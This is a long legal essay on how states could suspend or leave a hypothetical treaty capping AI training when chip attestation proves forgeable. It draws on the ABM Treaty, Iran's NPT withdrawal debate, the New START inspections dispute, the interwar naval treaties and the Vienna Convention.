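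Russia did not challenge the American withdrawal on legal grounds. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Kirgis had warned that if Russia acquiesced, the American grounds could become a precedent for leaving other arms control treaties with similar clauses. Ahlström similarly wrote that neither withdrawing state had yet suffered for its decision, and that this might lower the threshold for others to withdraw.

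A's case is strong by that standard, because the forged attestation concerns the treaty's own verification system and is a recent event that anyone can check by reading the university's paper.

### Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iran has come closer to withdrawing from the NPT than any state since North Korea. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has had no access to key sites since the June 2025 strikes. On 9 September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

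Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies had attacked the sites, disrupted verification and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for the resolution. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* also reports that Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the attacks. The United States, a party to the NPT, took part in the bombing, and Iran is itself refusing access, so this is not a no-fault verification failure. It resembles one in that outside force interrupted the inspections.

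After the vote, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal under Article X. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* lists their reasons:

- International bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities.
- Attackers had bombed and sabotaged those facilities and killed nuclear scientists.
- Iran had not received the peaceful nuclear benefits that the treaty promises.
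- Others had misused IAEA inspections for espionage and political pressure.

The attacks fit the clause best, since they are recent, exceptional and aimed at facilities that the treaty's inspectors monitor. The complaint about lost benefits concerns the treaty's subject matter but is a long-standing grievance, not an event. The lawmakers also objected to "structural discrimination". If they meant the NPT's division between states with and without nuclear weapons, that division has been in the treaty since 1968, and Iran accepted it when it joined.

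They argued that accepting close supervision had only helped Iran's enemies identify and target it. Under an AI treaty, State B could invoke the same clause if it believed that someone had used inspection reports to plan an attack on its data centres, even if every chip was working perfectly.

None of this amounted to withdrawal. On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported the bill to leave the treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана рассмотрит проект выхода из ДНЯО в срочном порядке* explains that passing the bill would not by itself take Iran out, because Article X requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. Within Iran, the supreme leader would have the final say over a decision by the National Security Council, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say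 Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On 12 November, the clerical assembly that oversees the supreme leader called a review of withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity".

TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* reports that one lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, claimed on 21 November that the strikes had already pushed Iran out of the treaty and that it needed no further announcement. This is legally wrong because Article X has no automatic exit, however extreme the events, and a state that sends no notice remains bound. Two days later, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that nobody had informed the ministry of a decision and that Iran was still a party fulfilling its obligations. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the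 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* also found no information that Iran had sent a formal notice.

Iran has also used the clause for bargaining. Its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said in September that the decision on NPT withdrawal would depend on Washington's behaviour, and in the same interview urged Washington to accept Iran's conditions for ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). A government may sincerely believe that events have endangered it and still offer to stay in exchange for concessions. But if A announced that it would remain under the cap in return for lower tariffs, B would question whether the failure of attestation was A's real concern.

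### An exit where A needs a repair

The clause's main defect for State A is that it allows only withdrawal. A may instead want to pause part of the treaty for two months, or to have extra inspections until engineers replace the chips.

Leaving would also make A's original problem worse. A would withdraw because the chance of catching a secret run had fallen to 0.70, but it would then lose its right to inspect B's and C's data centres and have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever B and C chose to show it. The IAEA's inspections in Iran similarly depend on the NPT. There were 493 of them in the year to June 2025, according to Kommersant.

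B and C would remain bound to each other, but they might soon withdraw too once A was free to train models of any size. Russia announced its withdrawal from START II, a treaty cutting nuclear warheads, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. It cited both the American withdrawal and the American failure to ratify START II, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*.

The ABM Treaty required its joint commission to consider proposed amendments and changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed an amendment that would have allowed a limited defence based in Alaska. The commission was meeting in Geneva when the United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and Ifft had to tell the other delegations about two hours later. The withdrawal clause did not require the United States to exhaust the commission's procedures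 first.

Ifft thinks the talks probably had no chance, since the Russians showed no flexibility and the Americans hinted that they would ask for more. But seventeen years later, the United States had tested and deployed much less than people had expected. He judges that the changes needed to make those activities legal would have been "substantive but not monumental", so an amended treaty might have been enough.

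A could use the clause to obtain a repair indirectly. It would give notice of withdrawal, offer to stay if B accepted extra inspections, and revoke the notice if B agreed within three months. This method is crude because, if B refuses, A must either leave a treaty it wanted to keep or back down and make its next threat less credible. During the notice period, A's companies would also prepare to train larger models once the period ended, and would lobby against any agreement that stopped them.

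### The case for an easy exit

An easy exit may nevertheless be what persuades A to join. Suppose A values the treaty at 5 units if verification lasts, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that verification will fail beyond repair. If A were then trapped under the cap, it would lose 60 units. Joining without an exit is worth

(0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 60) = −1.5

so A stays out. If an exit would limit the loss to 10 units, joining is worth

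(0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 10) = 3.5

and A signs. A legal exit may also reduce the temptation to cheat. In the summer of 2001 a Pentagon review found that some planned missile tests could violate the ABM Treaty. According to NTI, the deputy defence secretary said that the United States would postpone or change the tests if it could not agree on amendments with Russia. A government that can leave on six months' notice has less reason to break the rules in secret.

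But B and C would have the same exit, and A must allow for the chance that one of them will use it as a pretext. Suppose that chance is 20 per cent and would cost A 20 units, because A held back while the other state prepared to race ahead. Joining is then worth

(0.7 × 5) − (0.1 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = −1.5

which is no better than a treaty with no exit at all.

The NPT's record suggests that 20 per cent is too high for most treaties. In more than half a century, North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. Most members, however, had no nuclear weapons programme ready to proceed once they left. Any state that signed a cap on AI training would probably have companies ready to exceed it, so its government would gain more from a pretext to withdraw.

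## How suspension is done, and the New START inspections dispute

If State A wants to suspend the treaty rather than withdraw from it, it cannot stop performing at once, even with a good ground under the Vienna Convention. It must first follow a procedure that takes months even if nobody objects.

### Notice, objection and deadlock

Articles 65 to 67, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text, apply to any party that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds:

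1. The party notifies the others in writing of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons.
2. It waits at least three months after they receive the notice, except in cases of special urgency.
3. If nobody objects, it may carry out the measure by sending the others a formal instrument.
4. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

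The head of state, head of government or foreign minister normally signs the instrument. If anyone else signs it, the other parties may ask for proof of authority. The International Law Commission wanted this formality because governments had sometimes denounced treaties at moments of tension through public statements not addressed to the other side. A's president therefore cannot suspend the cap in a speech.

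If the parties have found no solution twelve months after an objection, any of them may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side has sixty days to name two conciliators, the four have another sixty to choose a chairman, and the commission then has a year to issue a non-binding report. If B objects on day 30, the report might not arrive until about day 880, even if A asks for conciliation as soon as it can.

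The Convention doesn't specify who prevails if the parties are still deadlocked after that. The Commission had seen that requiring mutual consent to end a treaty would give the objecting state a veto, while accepting a bare claim would let a state escape on any pretext. Some members wanted the International Court of Justice to decide such disputes, but others thought this unrealistic. The Commission's draft, which did not yet include conciliation, left each government "to appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands". A would probably be in much the same position after a failed conciliation. It could suspend the treaty, but if its ground turned out to be bad, it would itself be in breach.

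A state that is not a party to the Convention may have fewer procedural obligations, because the settlement procedures were probably new law in 1969. Such a state could plausibly refuse conciliation, but it would find it harder to justify giving no notice at all, given the general duty of good faith.

### Suspending only part of the treaty

A might prefer to suspend only the attestation clauses and leave the cap and the inspections in place, but under Article 44 it must normally invoke a ground against the whole treaty. The Commission meant the exception for separable clauses to cover secondary provisions, not those that were an essential basis of the other parties' consent.

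That condition makes it hard to use changed circumstances to suspend the attestation clauses alone. To win under Article 62, A has to show that reliable attestation was an essential basis of the parties' consent. To suspend only the attestation clauses, it also has to show that B and C did not regard those clauses as essential. Stronger evidence for the first point makes the second harder to prove. A could end up with a right to suspend the whole treaty, including a cap it wanted to keep.

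For material breach, by contrast, Article 60 expressly allows suspension "in whole or in part". A right to suspend granted by the treaty itself applies to the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a clause that mentions only "suspension" would not let A choose which parts to suspend.

Suspending by agreement avoids these problems. Under Article 57, all the parties can suspend operation at any time by consent. Under Article 58, A and B could suspend some provisions between themselves, provided the treaty doesn't prohibit it, C's rights are unaffected and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's purpose. They would have to notify C. A and B could, for example, agree to stop sending each other worthless attestation statements, but they could not suspend the cap between themselves, because C relies on both of them to observe it.

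### The first ninety days

Suppose A learns of the flaw on day 1, when the university publishes its paper, and B and C receive A's written notice on day 5. The three months then end around day 96. On day 90 A must still observe the cap, share its logs and admit inspectors, even if nobody has objected.

Before then, A can still ask for talks, test the attack in its own laboratories and propose extra inspections. If B and C agree, the three can suspend the attestation clauses on day 10, because suspension by consent has no waiting period. If a patch works on day 60, A can revoke its notice.

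A might also claim special urgency, which the Convention does not define. It could argue that C might finish a forbidden run before day 96, and that the remaining layers would have only about a one-in-four chance of catching it by then. B could answer that those layers are still working and that A has no evidence of a run. I expect A's argument would be stronger if every layer had failed. Even a successful claim would only shorten the wait, and B could still object.

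If A stops sharing data without giving notice, it may still have a defence. Under Article 65(5), a state can give notice in answer to a complaint that it has violated the treaty. The Commission thought this might happen as late as a hearing before a tribunal, particularly in cases of error, impossibility or changed circumstances. But late notice helps A only if it had a valid ground, and by then A may have lost that ground through its own conduct.

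### What a year of silence costs

Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke certain grounds for invalidating, ending or suspending a treaty if, after learning the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty continues in operation or acts as though it accepts this. The Commission worried that a state might discover an error or a breach, carry on as usual, and raise the matter much later when it wanted to get out of the treaty for some other reason.

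There is no fixed deadline, so A does not automatically lose its grounds by staying silent for a year, but its conduct during that year matters. If A keeps accepting attestation reports without comment and votes for a budget to continue the system, B can fairly say that A has acquiesced. If A signs a statement on day 200 that the treaty "remains fully operational", it may lose its grounds that day. If A obeys the cap but writes to B and C every few months to reserve its rights, it should keep them. Sending a letter takes almost no effort, so A has little excuse for not doing it.

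A could also dispute when it learned the facts. The university might have forged one chip's statements in a laboratory, and somebody might show nine months later that the attack works on a whole data centre. A could say that it learned how serious the problem was only from the second result. B would reply that A knew enough to protest after the first paper.

A can lose its claims of error, material breach and changed circumstances by staying silent. The Commission's draft also included impossibility of performance, but the final Article 45 leaves it out. The article also leaves intact any right to withdraw under the treaty's own terms, so A could still use a supreme-interests clause after a year, although B would ask why the danger had become extraordinary only then.

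### What A must not do during a suspension

If A lawfully suspends the whole treaty, the cap does not bind it during the suspension, but Article 72 still requires it not to obstruct the treaty's resumption. The Commission's draft prohibited only acts tending to make resumption impossible. The final wording is wider, since an act can obstruct resumption without preventing it.

A would violate this duty if it removed the power meters, deleted logs that inspectors would need or rebuilt data centres so that nobody could inspect them. Training a model above the cap is a harder case, because A would keep the advantage and that could make B and C reluctant to resume. But the suspension permits training above the cap, and a suspension that forbade it would release A from very little. A is therefore probably free to train the model, but not to dismantle the means of checking later ones. Parties that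 want a different rule would need to write it into the treaty.

### Inspections under New START stop by agreement

New START shows how governments handled a loss of verification that was neither side's fault, under a treaty with no provision for suspension. The 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could carry out up to eighteen on-site inspections a year. They also exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, dealt with implementation problems.

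In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (American Journal of International Law, 2023). They had carried out 328 inspections by then. Neither accused the other of causing the interruption, and neither needed to prove a change of circumstances or a material breach. The data exchanges and notifications continued.

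The agreement worked for more than two years. Its weakness was that the governments had not settled how inspections would restart. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that they had discussed this without success since mid-2021. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and in early August it notified Russia that it intended to conduct an inspection. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the notice "worked as the trigger" for what followed, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

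### An exemption for every facility

On 8 August 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. It relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty", as dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures* quotes it.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave two main reasons for the exemption. The first was that Western sanctions had ended normal flights between the countries, closed allied airspace to Russian inspectors' aircraft and made transit visas harder to get, while American inspectors faced no similar obstacles. The second was the continuing pandemic, with more than 120,000 new American cases a day. Russia promised to cancel the exemption as soon as the two sides had solved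 the problems with resuming inspections.

Russia's complaint about travel deserved an answer, because inspections that only one side could carry out would have been unfair. The United States replied that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas, that their aircraft had viable routes and that they could also take commercial flights (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

Even if Russia was right about the flights, the exemption clause was a poor fit for its complaint. Washington argued that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had named none. A fire at a missile base would be one such condition. Russia's main complaint was about access to American territory, not conditions at its own bases. Russia was using a clause about postponing visits as a way to stop the whole inspection system until it got better terms. But "exceptional cases"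 is broad language, and the part of the clause that Russia relied on does not expressly limit the reasons to local ones.

The natural place for this argument was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was due to meet in Cairo in late November. Russia postponed the meeting at short notice, citing the bad state of relations, and refused to reschedule it, although the protocol required a session within 45 days of the requested date. Russia's refusal to meet made its position much weaker, because a government that says practical problems prevent inspections has little reason to avoid the body that could solve them.

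In a January 2023 report, the State Department found that Russia was violating its obligations to allow inspections and to convene the commission. It also found that Russia had probably stayed below the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that its noncompliance did not threaten American national security. But it warned that a continued lack of inspections threatened America's ability to verify compliance with that limit. The pause in inspections, which had begun through no party's fault, was now an alleged violation, even though no inspection equipment had failed.

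### Russia suspends the treaty

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. He said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry alleged a material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. It promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep sending notices of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

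Russia's allegation of breach concerned 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had converted them so that they would no longer count towards the treaty's limits, but Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, which was the treaty's limit, so counting these 97 would have put it over by 97. The United States denied any violation and said it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers for Russia to examine.

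Article 45 is a problem for this claim. Russia had complained about the conversions for years, yet in 2021 it agreed to extend the treaty until 2026. If it knew the relevant facts then, the extension looks like express agreement that the treaty should continue in operation. Russia could reply that it had protested throughout and that the violation was continuing. Its position is stronger than if it had stayed silent, but this reply does not fully explain why it agreed to the extension.

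Russia argued that circumstances had changed because America sought Russia's "strategic defeat", contrary to principles in the treaty's preamble. Russia presumably cited the preamble to show that those principles were an essential basis of consent. But much of the hostility Russia described was a response to its own invasion of Ukraine, and a state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation owed to the other party.

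Russia's suspension also took effect quickly, on 28 February, a week after Putin's speech. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice. *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (Lewis, 2023) notes that Russia is a party to the Convention and the United States is only a signatory, so its procedure did not apply between them as a treaty obligation. Russia would still have struggled to call the matter specially urgent, since the dispute over conversions was years old.

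Russia's promise to respect the limits fits a partial suspension, which is easier to justify under Article 60 than under Article 62. The promise could also have been a voluntary policy. The difference matters to the United States because a state can abandon a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia remained bound. On that view, each notification that Russia failed to send was a further violation. No court ruled on the dispute. Lewis observes that in 2007 Russia suspended an earlier treaty, on conventional forces in Europe, and that America's refusal to recognise that suspension made no material difference to what Russia did.

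### Countermeasures require a wrongful act

The United States responded to Russia's violations of New START with countermeasures, though it could have suspended the treaty. A countermeasure is non-performance that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits as a proportionate response to another state's wrongful act. In March 2023 the United States withheld its twice-yearly data, and on 1 June it announced four countermeasures in total. It stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers, as Russia already had, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023). It kept to the treaty's central limits and said the measures were reversible.

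Suspending the treaty would have released Russia from performing it towards the United States as well. By taking countermeasures instead, Washington could withhold its own data and still insist that Russia owed inspections, notifications and meetings. An American official told reporters that the aim was to encourage Russia to comply "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves". In May the United States voluntarily published its overall weapons totals, which limited the loss of transparency.

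State A has no such option after an innocent failure. A countermeasure is meant to bring a state that has broken its obligations back into compliance, and B and C are already complying. If A withheld its power-monitoring data to make B accept inspections that the treaty does not require, A would itself be in violation. If the power-monitoring clause is essential to the treaty, B may be able to invoke that violation as a material breach.

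A also takes a risk if it acts on suspicion alone. If A withholds data because it believes B sabotaged the chips, and investigators then blame a criminal gang, A will have acted unlawfully even if its belief was sincere. A would be safer using pressure that breaks no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. For example, it could cancel a voluntary research programme with B or refuse to discuss a trade deal, provided it had not promised B the programme or the talks.

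### The treaty expires

Neither side changed course. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) said that Russia had continued to violate several provisions in 2024. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale that year, but the report said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*). Two years earlier, the department had thought Russia was probably below the limit. The United States could still detect a large build-up with its remaining sources, but it could no longer tell whether Russia was above or below the warhead limit.

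The suspension lasted almost three years. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post from the Fordham International Law Journal, points out that the Vienna Convention sets no maximum length for a suspension. The suspension also didn't delay New START's expiry date, so a party could wait for the treaty to run out without having to withdraw.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the inspections that had stopped for the pandemic never resumed. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 11 February Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the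 old limits only as long as the United States did. A senior American official said that the United States could add to its deployed forces if the president ordered it. Liang also reports that the two sides had discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. That month the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits.

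### Lost access and broken instruments

Under New START, inspectors lost access to the sites, but an American inspector who reached a Russian base in 2023 could have checked its warheads as reliably as in 2019. The State Department could therefore say that Russia needed only to allow inspections and attend a meeting. State A has instead lost a working instrument, so the attestation statements will still be forgeable even if B opens every data centre to A's inspectors.

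The cause of the interruption was also much easier to agree on, because both governments could see the pandemic and neither suspected the other of causing it. After a break in attestation, A would have to ask whether B had known about the flaw or used it, and that suspicion could make even a short agreed pause difficult to negotiate. With more than two parties, a pause for all of them would also need every party's consent.

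Restarting inspections would have restored more than repairing attestation can. Inspectors who return to a missile base after several years can still count the warheads there now, but installing sound replacement chips cannot show whether C trained a forbidden model while the old chips' attestations could be forged.

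## Treaties that named a trigger other than breach

New START gave the two governments no rule for restarting inspections after the pandemic. Other arms treaties have named events other than a breach that allow states to renegotiate, respond or leave. The most detailed clauses are in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France had to apply one of these clauses because they could not find out what Japan was building.

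### The right to call a meeting

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Article XXI has two provisions on change (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

The first applied if "any change of circumstances" materially affected a power's naval defence needs, "in the opinion of that Power". The other powers then had to meet it in conference to reconsider the treaty. State A could pass this test on the day the university published its paper. B and C would have to attend the conference, but it could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so they could refuse every proposal.

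The second provision required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, in view of "possible technical and scientific developments", whether or not anything had gone wrong. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so this duty would have arisen in August 1931, more than a year after a further naval treaty was signed in London. A fixed date saves the parties from arguing about whether a development is important enough to discuss. But it does little for A in an emergency, because if attestation broke in the third year, A would have to wait five more.

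Only war allowed a power to suspend its obligations. Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of them until hostilities ended if it considered that the war affected its naval defence and notified the others. It still could not turn scrapped ships back into warships or take warships that its yards were building for other countries. If the remaining powers could not agree on temporary changes among themselves, any of them could suspend the same obligations. All the powers would meet after the war.

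Japan ended the Washington treaty without relying on any of these provisions. Its notice, which appears in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cited Article XXIII. Under that article, any one of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. The article required no reason, so Japan did not have to show that anything had changed.

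### Escalator clauses

Later naval treaties had escalator clauses, which let a power exceed a limit rather than just ask for a meeting. Under the clause in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a power could do this if it believed its security had been materially affected by new shipbuilding in countries not bound by the same limits. It had to tell the other parties how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and they could then add tonnage in proportion.

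Japan later prepared to use this clause to keep some old submarines. The U.S. State Department replied that it did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its own needs, and it thanked Japan for settling the matter in a way that satisfied everyone.

One trigger in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which the United States, Britain and France signed in London in 1936, was automatic. Article 4 limited battleships' guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by a deadline no later than 1 April 1937. Nobody had to assess that state's motives or declare an emergency. According to Hansard (1938), the limit in force by June 1938 was 16 inches.

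Article 25 applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits on size or guns. Each party could then depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. A party that wished to do so first had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why, and the parties had to consult on keeping any departure to a minimum. After three months it could proceed, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

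Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, materially affected its security. The procedure was much the same, but the party could depart only from its declared building programme for the current year. A party could not count another party's construction within the treaty's limits as a change of circumstances, which ruled out an obvious pretext. If an AI treaty had the same exclusion, A could not cite B's training of twenty models just below the cap as a change of circumstances.

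### Japan refuses to disclose its plans

Japan was not a party to the 1936 treaty, and in February 1938 it refused to disclose its naval plans. According to *Details Refused*, a newspaper report from Washington, American officials took this as a challenge to an unlimited building race. They wanted to be free to build larger battleships, but they disagreed about which clause applied.

The *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the Navy wanted to use Article 25, which would lift the limits on ship size and guns for the rest of the treaty's term. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, objected that the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised or built a forbidden ship. He preferred Article 26, even though it covered only the current year's programme.

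Secretary of State Cordell Hull shared Davis's doubts. On 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) conceded there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to provide information definitely affected American security. His argument is close to State A's complaint, since he did not claim to know what Japan had built.

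Hull soon agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties wanted to, though he still thought Article 26 legally safer (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). He suggested explaining that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept reports that it was building or had authorised forbidden ships. The British note, summarised in the newspaper report *Navy Strength*, also relied on such reports and on Japan's refusal to give assurances.

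This was weak proof. Japan owed the parties no information under a treaty it had not joined, and a navy can have many reasons for keeping its plans secret. But the governments wanted the remedy in Article 25, which they could use only in response to a forbidden ship, so they treated the reports of one as true. An AI treaty that lets A respond only to a forbidden training run would put A under the same pressure. To respond, A would have to accuse C of a secret run when its real complaint was that it could no longer tell whether there had been one.

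However, A could not use Hull's argument from silence. Japan could have weakened the case against it by answering, but even if C answered every question and handed over all its logs, A would still not know whether the chips' statements were genuine.

The consultations that Article 25 required began in London on 12 April, according to Kennedy in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Hull had insisted that the United States did not intend to accept any upper limit on the size of battleships or their guns. Yet the consultations led to a protocol, which the three governments signed on 30 June, that raised the size limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the limit on guns at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure on which the parties could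 agree. He added that Britain did not intend for the present to build any battleship above 40,000 tons.

### Easy triggers with small consequences

In 1966 the International Law Commission explained that the doctrine of changed circumstances should not be confined to treaties with no end date, because some fixed-term treaties already contained a version of it. As examples it cited Article XXI of the Washington treaty, Article 26 of the London treaty and the 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits.

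The two naval clauses set a lower threshold than Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. A power needed only to believe that a change of circumstances had materially affected its security. The change did not have to be fundamental or unforeseen, or to have transformed the parties' obligations. But the clauses gave the power much less than Article 62 does, since neither let it leave the treaty. The 1922 clause gave it a conference, and the 1936 clause freed it from its building programme for a year.

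States can more readily accept a trigger that is easy to invoke when the consequence is small. B would have good reason to object if A could decide alone that attestation had failed and then abandon the cap. B would have less to fear if A's decision only obliged the parties to meet, or gave all of them extra inspections for a year.

Under Article 29 of the London treaty, none of the treaty's provisions "shall constitute a precedent for any future treaty". This weakens any claim that the treaty helped to create a general rule, but negotiators can still copy a clause they find useful.

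### Lawful events in later treaties

The ABM Treaty of 1972 named a purely technical event as a trigger. NTI describes an agreed statement that applied if missile defences based on "other physical principles" appeared. The two sides then had to discuss specific limits on them in the treaty's joint commission but, as with the Washington treaty's conference on technology, did not have to agree.

Article XIX(3) of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe lets a party withdraw if another party builds up arms outside the treaty's limits. The 1936 treaty, by contrast, ruled out complaints about building within its limits. The clause covers cases where a state upsets the balance of forces without breaching the treaty and the others may need to respond. It would be of little use to A after an innocent failure of attestation, because B and C have not built up anything.

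### Warnings that one state gives in advance

A state can also announce which events would make it consider leaving a treaty. In 1972 the United States declared that failure to agree on wider limits on offensive weapons within five years could be a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The five years ran out in 1977, two years before the SALT II treaty was signed, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty until 2002, when it withdrew, citing other reasons.

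Russia gave a similar warning in 2001, when President Vladimir Putin said that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would give Russia the right to leave START I and START II, two treaties on offensive weapons. After the United States withdrew, Russia left only START II.

The closest precedent for State A is a safeguard that President Bill Clinton announced in 1995, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Under it, the United States might withdraw from the ban if it lost confidence in a key type of warhead. A warhead can become doubtful through age or a hidden design fault, through no other state's fault. The safeguard also required only a loss of confidence, not proof that the weapon would fail. Similarly, State A has lost confidence in attestation without knowing that anyone has forged a statement.

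A state that leaves a test ban can test the warhead it doubts and perhaps restore its confidence, but leaving the AI treaty would not repair attestation.

These warnings did not have the same legal force as the naval clauses, because the other parties had not agreed to them. The International Law Commission noted in 1966 that when states sign or ratify a treaty, they often declare how they understand it. Such a declaration may only clarify the state's position. If it would exclude or vary the treaty's terms as they apply to that state, it is a reservation, whatever the state calls it.

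By that test, the American statement of 1972 looks like a clarification. The ABM Treaty's supreme-interests clause already let each side decide whether withdrawal was justified, and the statement gave an example of what the United States might decide. It did not require the United States to leave when the five years were up, or the Soviet Union to agree that leaving would be justified.

A similar declaration would still be useful to A as evidence. If A said at signature that a broken attestation scheme might endanger its supreme interests, B could hardly call that reason a pretext later. But the declaration would damage any plea under Article 62, since it would show that A had foreseen the failure. If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a declaration that A could leave after a failure would change A's obligations, so it would be an attempted reservation, not a clarification.

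A could avoid this uncertainty by getting B and C to agree to the statement in writing. The Commission treated an exchange of notes or an "agreed minute" as a treaty if the states meant international law to govern it. Even a short minute signed by all three governments would therefore give A more certainty than a long declaration of its own.

The table compares the main naval clauses with the three warnings.

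| Text | Event | Who judges it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, Article XXI, first provision | Any change materially affecting naval security | The affected power | Conference, with amendments only by agreement |
| Washington treaty, Article XXI, second provision | Eight years in force | Nobody, since the date decides | Conference on technical developments |
| London treaty of 1936, Article 25 | An outsider's ship above the limits | Each party judges how far it needs to respond | Departure from the limits after three months |
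| London treaty of 1936, Article 26 | Other changes materially affecting security | The affected party | Departure from one year's building programme after three months |
| American statement of 1972 | No wider limits on offensive weapons within five years | The United States | Possible withdrawal from the ABM Treaty |
| Clinton's safeguard of 1995 | Lost confidence in a key warhead type | The United States | Possible withdrawal from the test ban |
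| Putin's warning of 2001 | American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Russia | Possible withdrawal from START I and START II |

### Findings that do not allege guilt

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's model for safeguards agreements, also provides for a finding that the Agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material. Unlike a finding of non-compliance, this is not an accusation that the state has broken its obligations, and the Agency does not have to show that any material is missing.

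These words would describe A's position accurately. After the university's paper, nobody can use attestation to verify that C has stayed below the cap, and A can say so without suggesting that C has exceeded it. But the same words describe both a state whose equipment has failed and a state that has locked the inspectors out, so a treaty that imposed penalties for this finding alone would punish both.

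Security Council Resolution 2231, on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, uses the phrase "significant non-performance", which is a term of the resolution rather than of a treaty or one state's declaration. It is narrower than the Agency's phrase because it covers only a state's failure to do what it undertook to do. As with material breach, the answer for B would depend on whether it had promised working attestation or only reasonable measures. A and B would also argue about whether losing one layer out of three was "significant". Governments used the phrase against Iran in 2025 in a dispute that did involve blame, so neutral wording does not by itself limit a clause to failures that are no party's fault.

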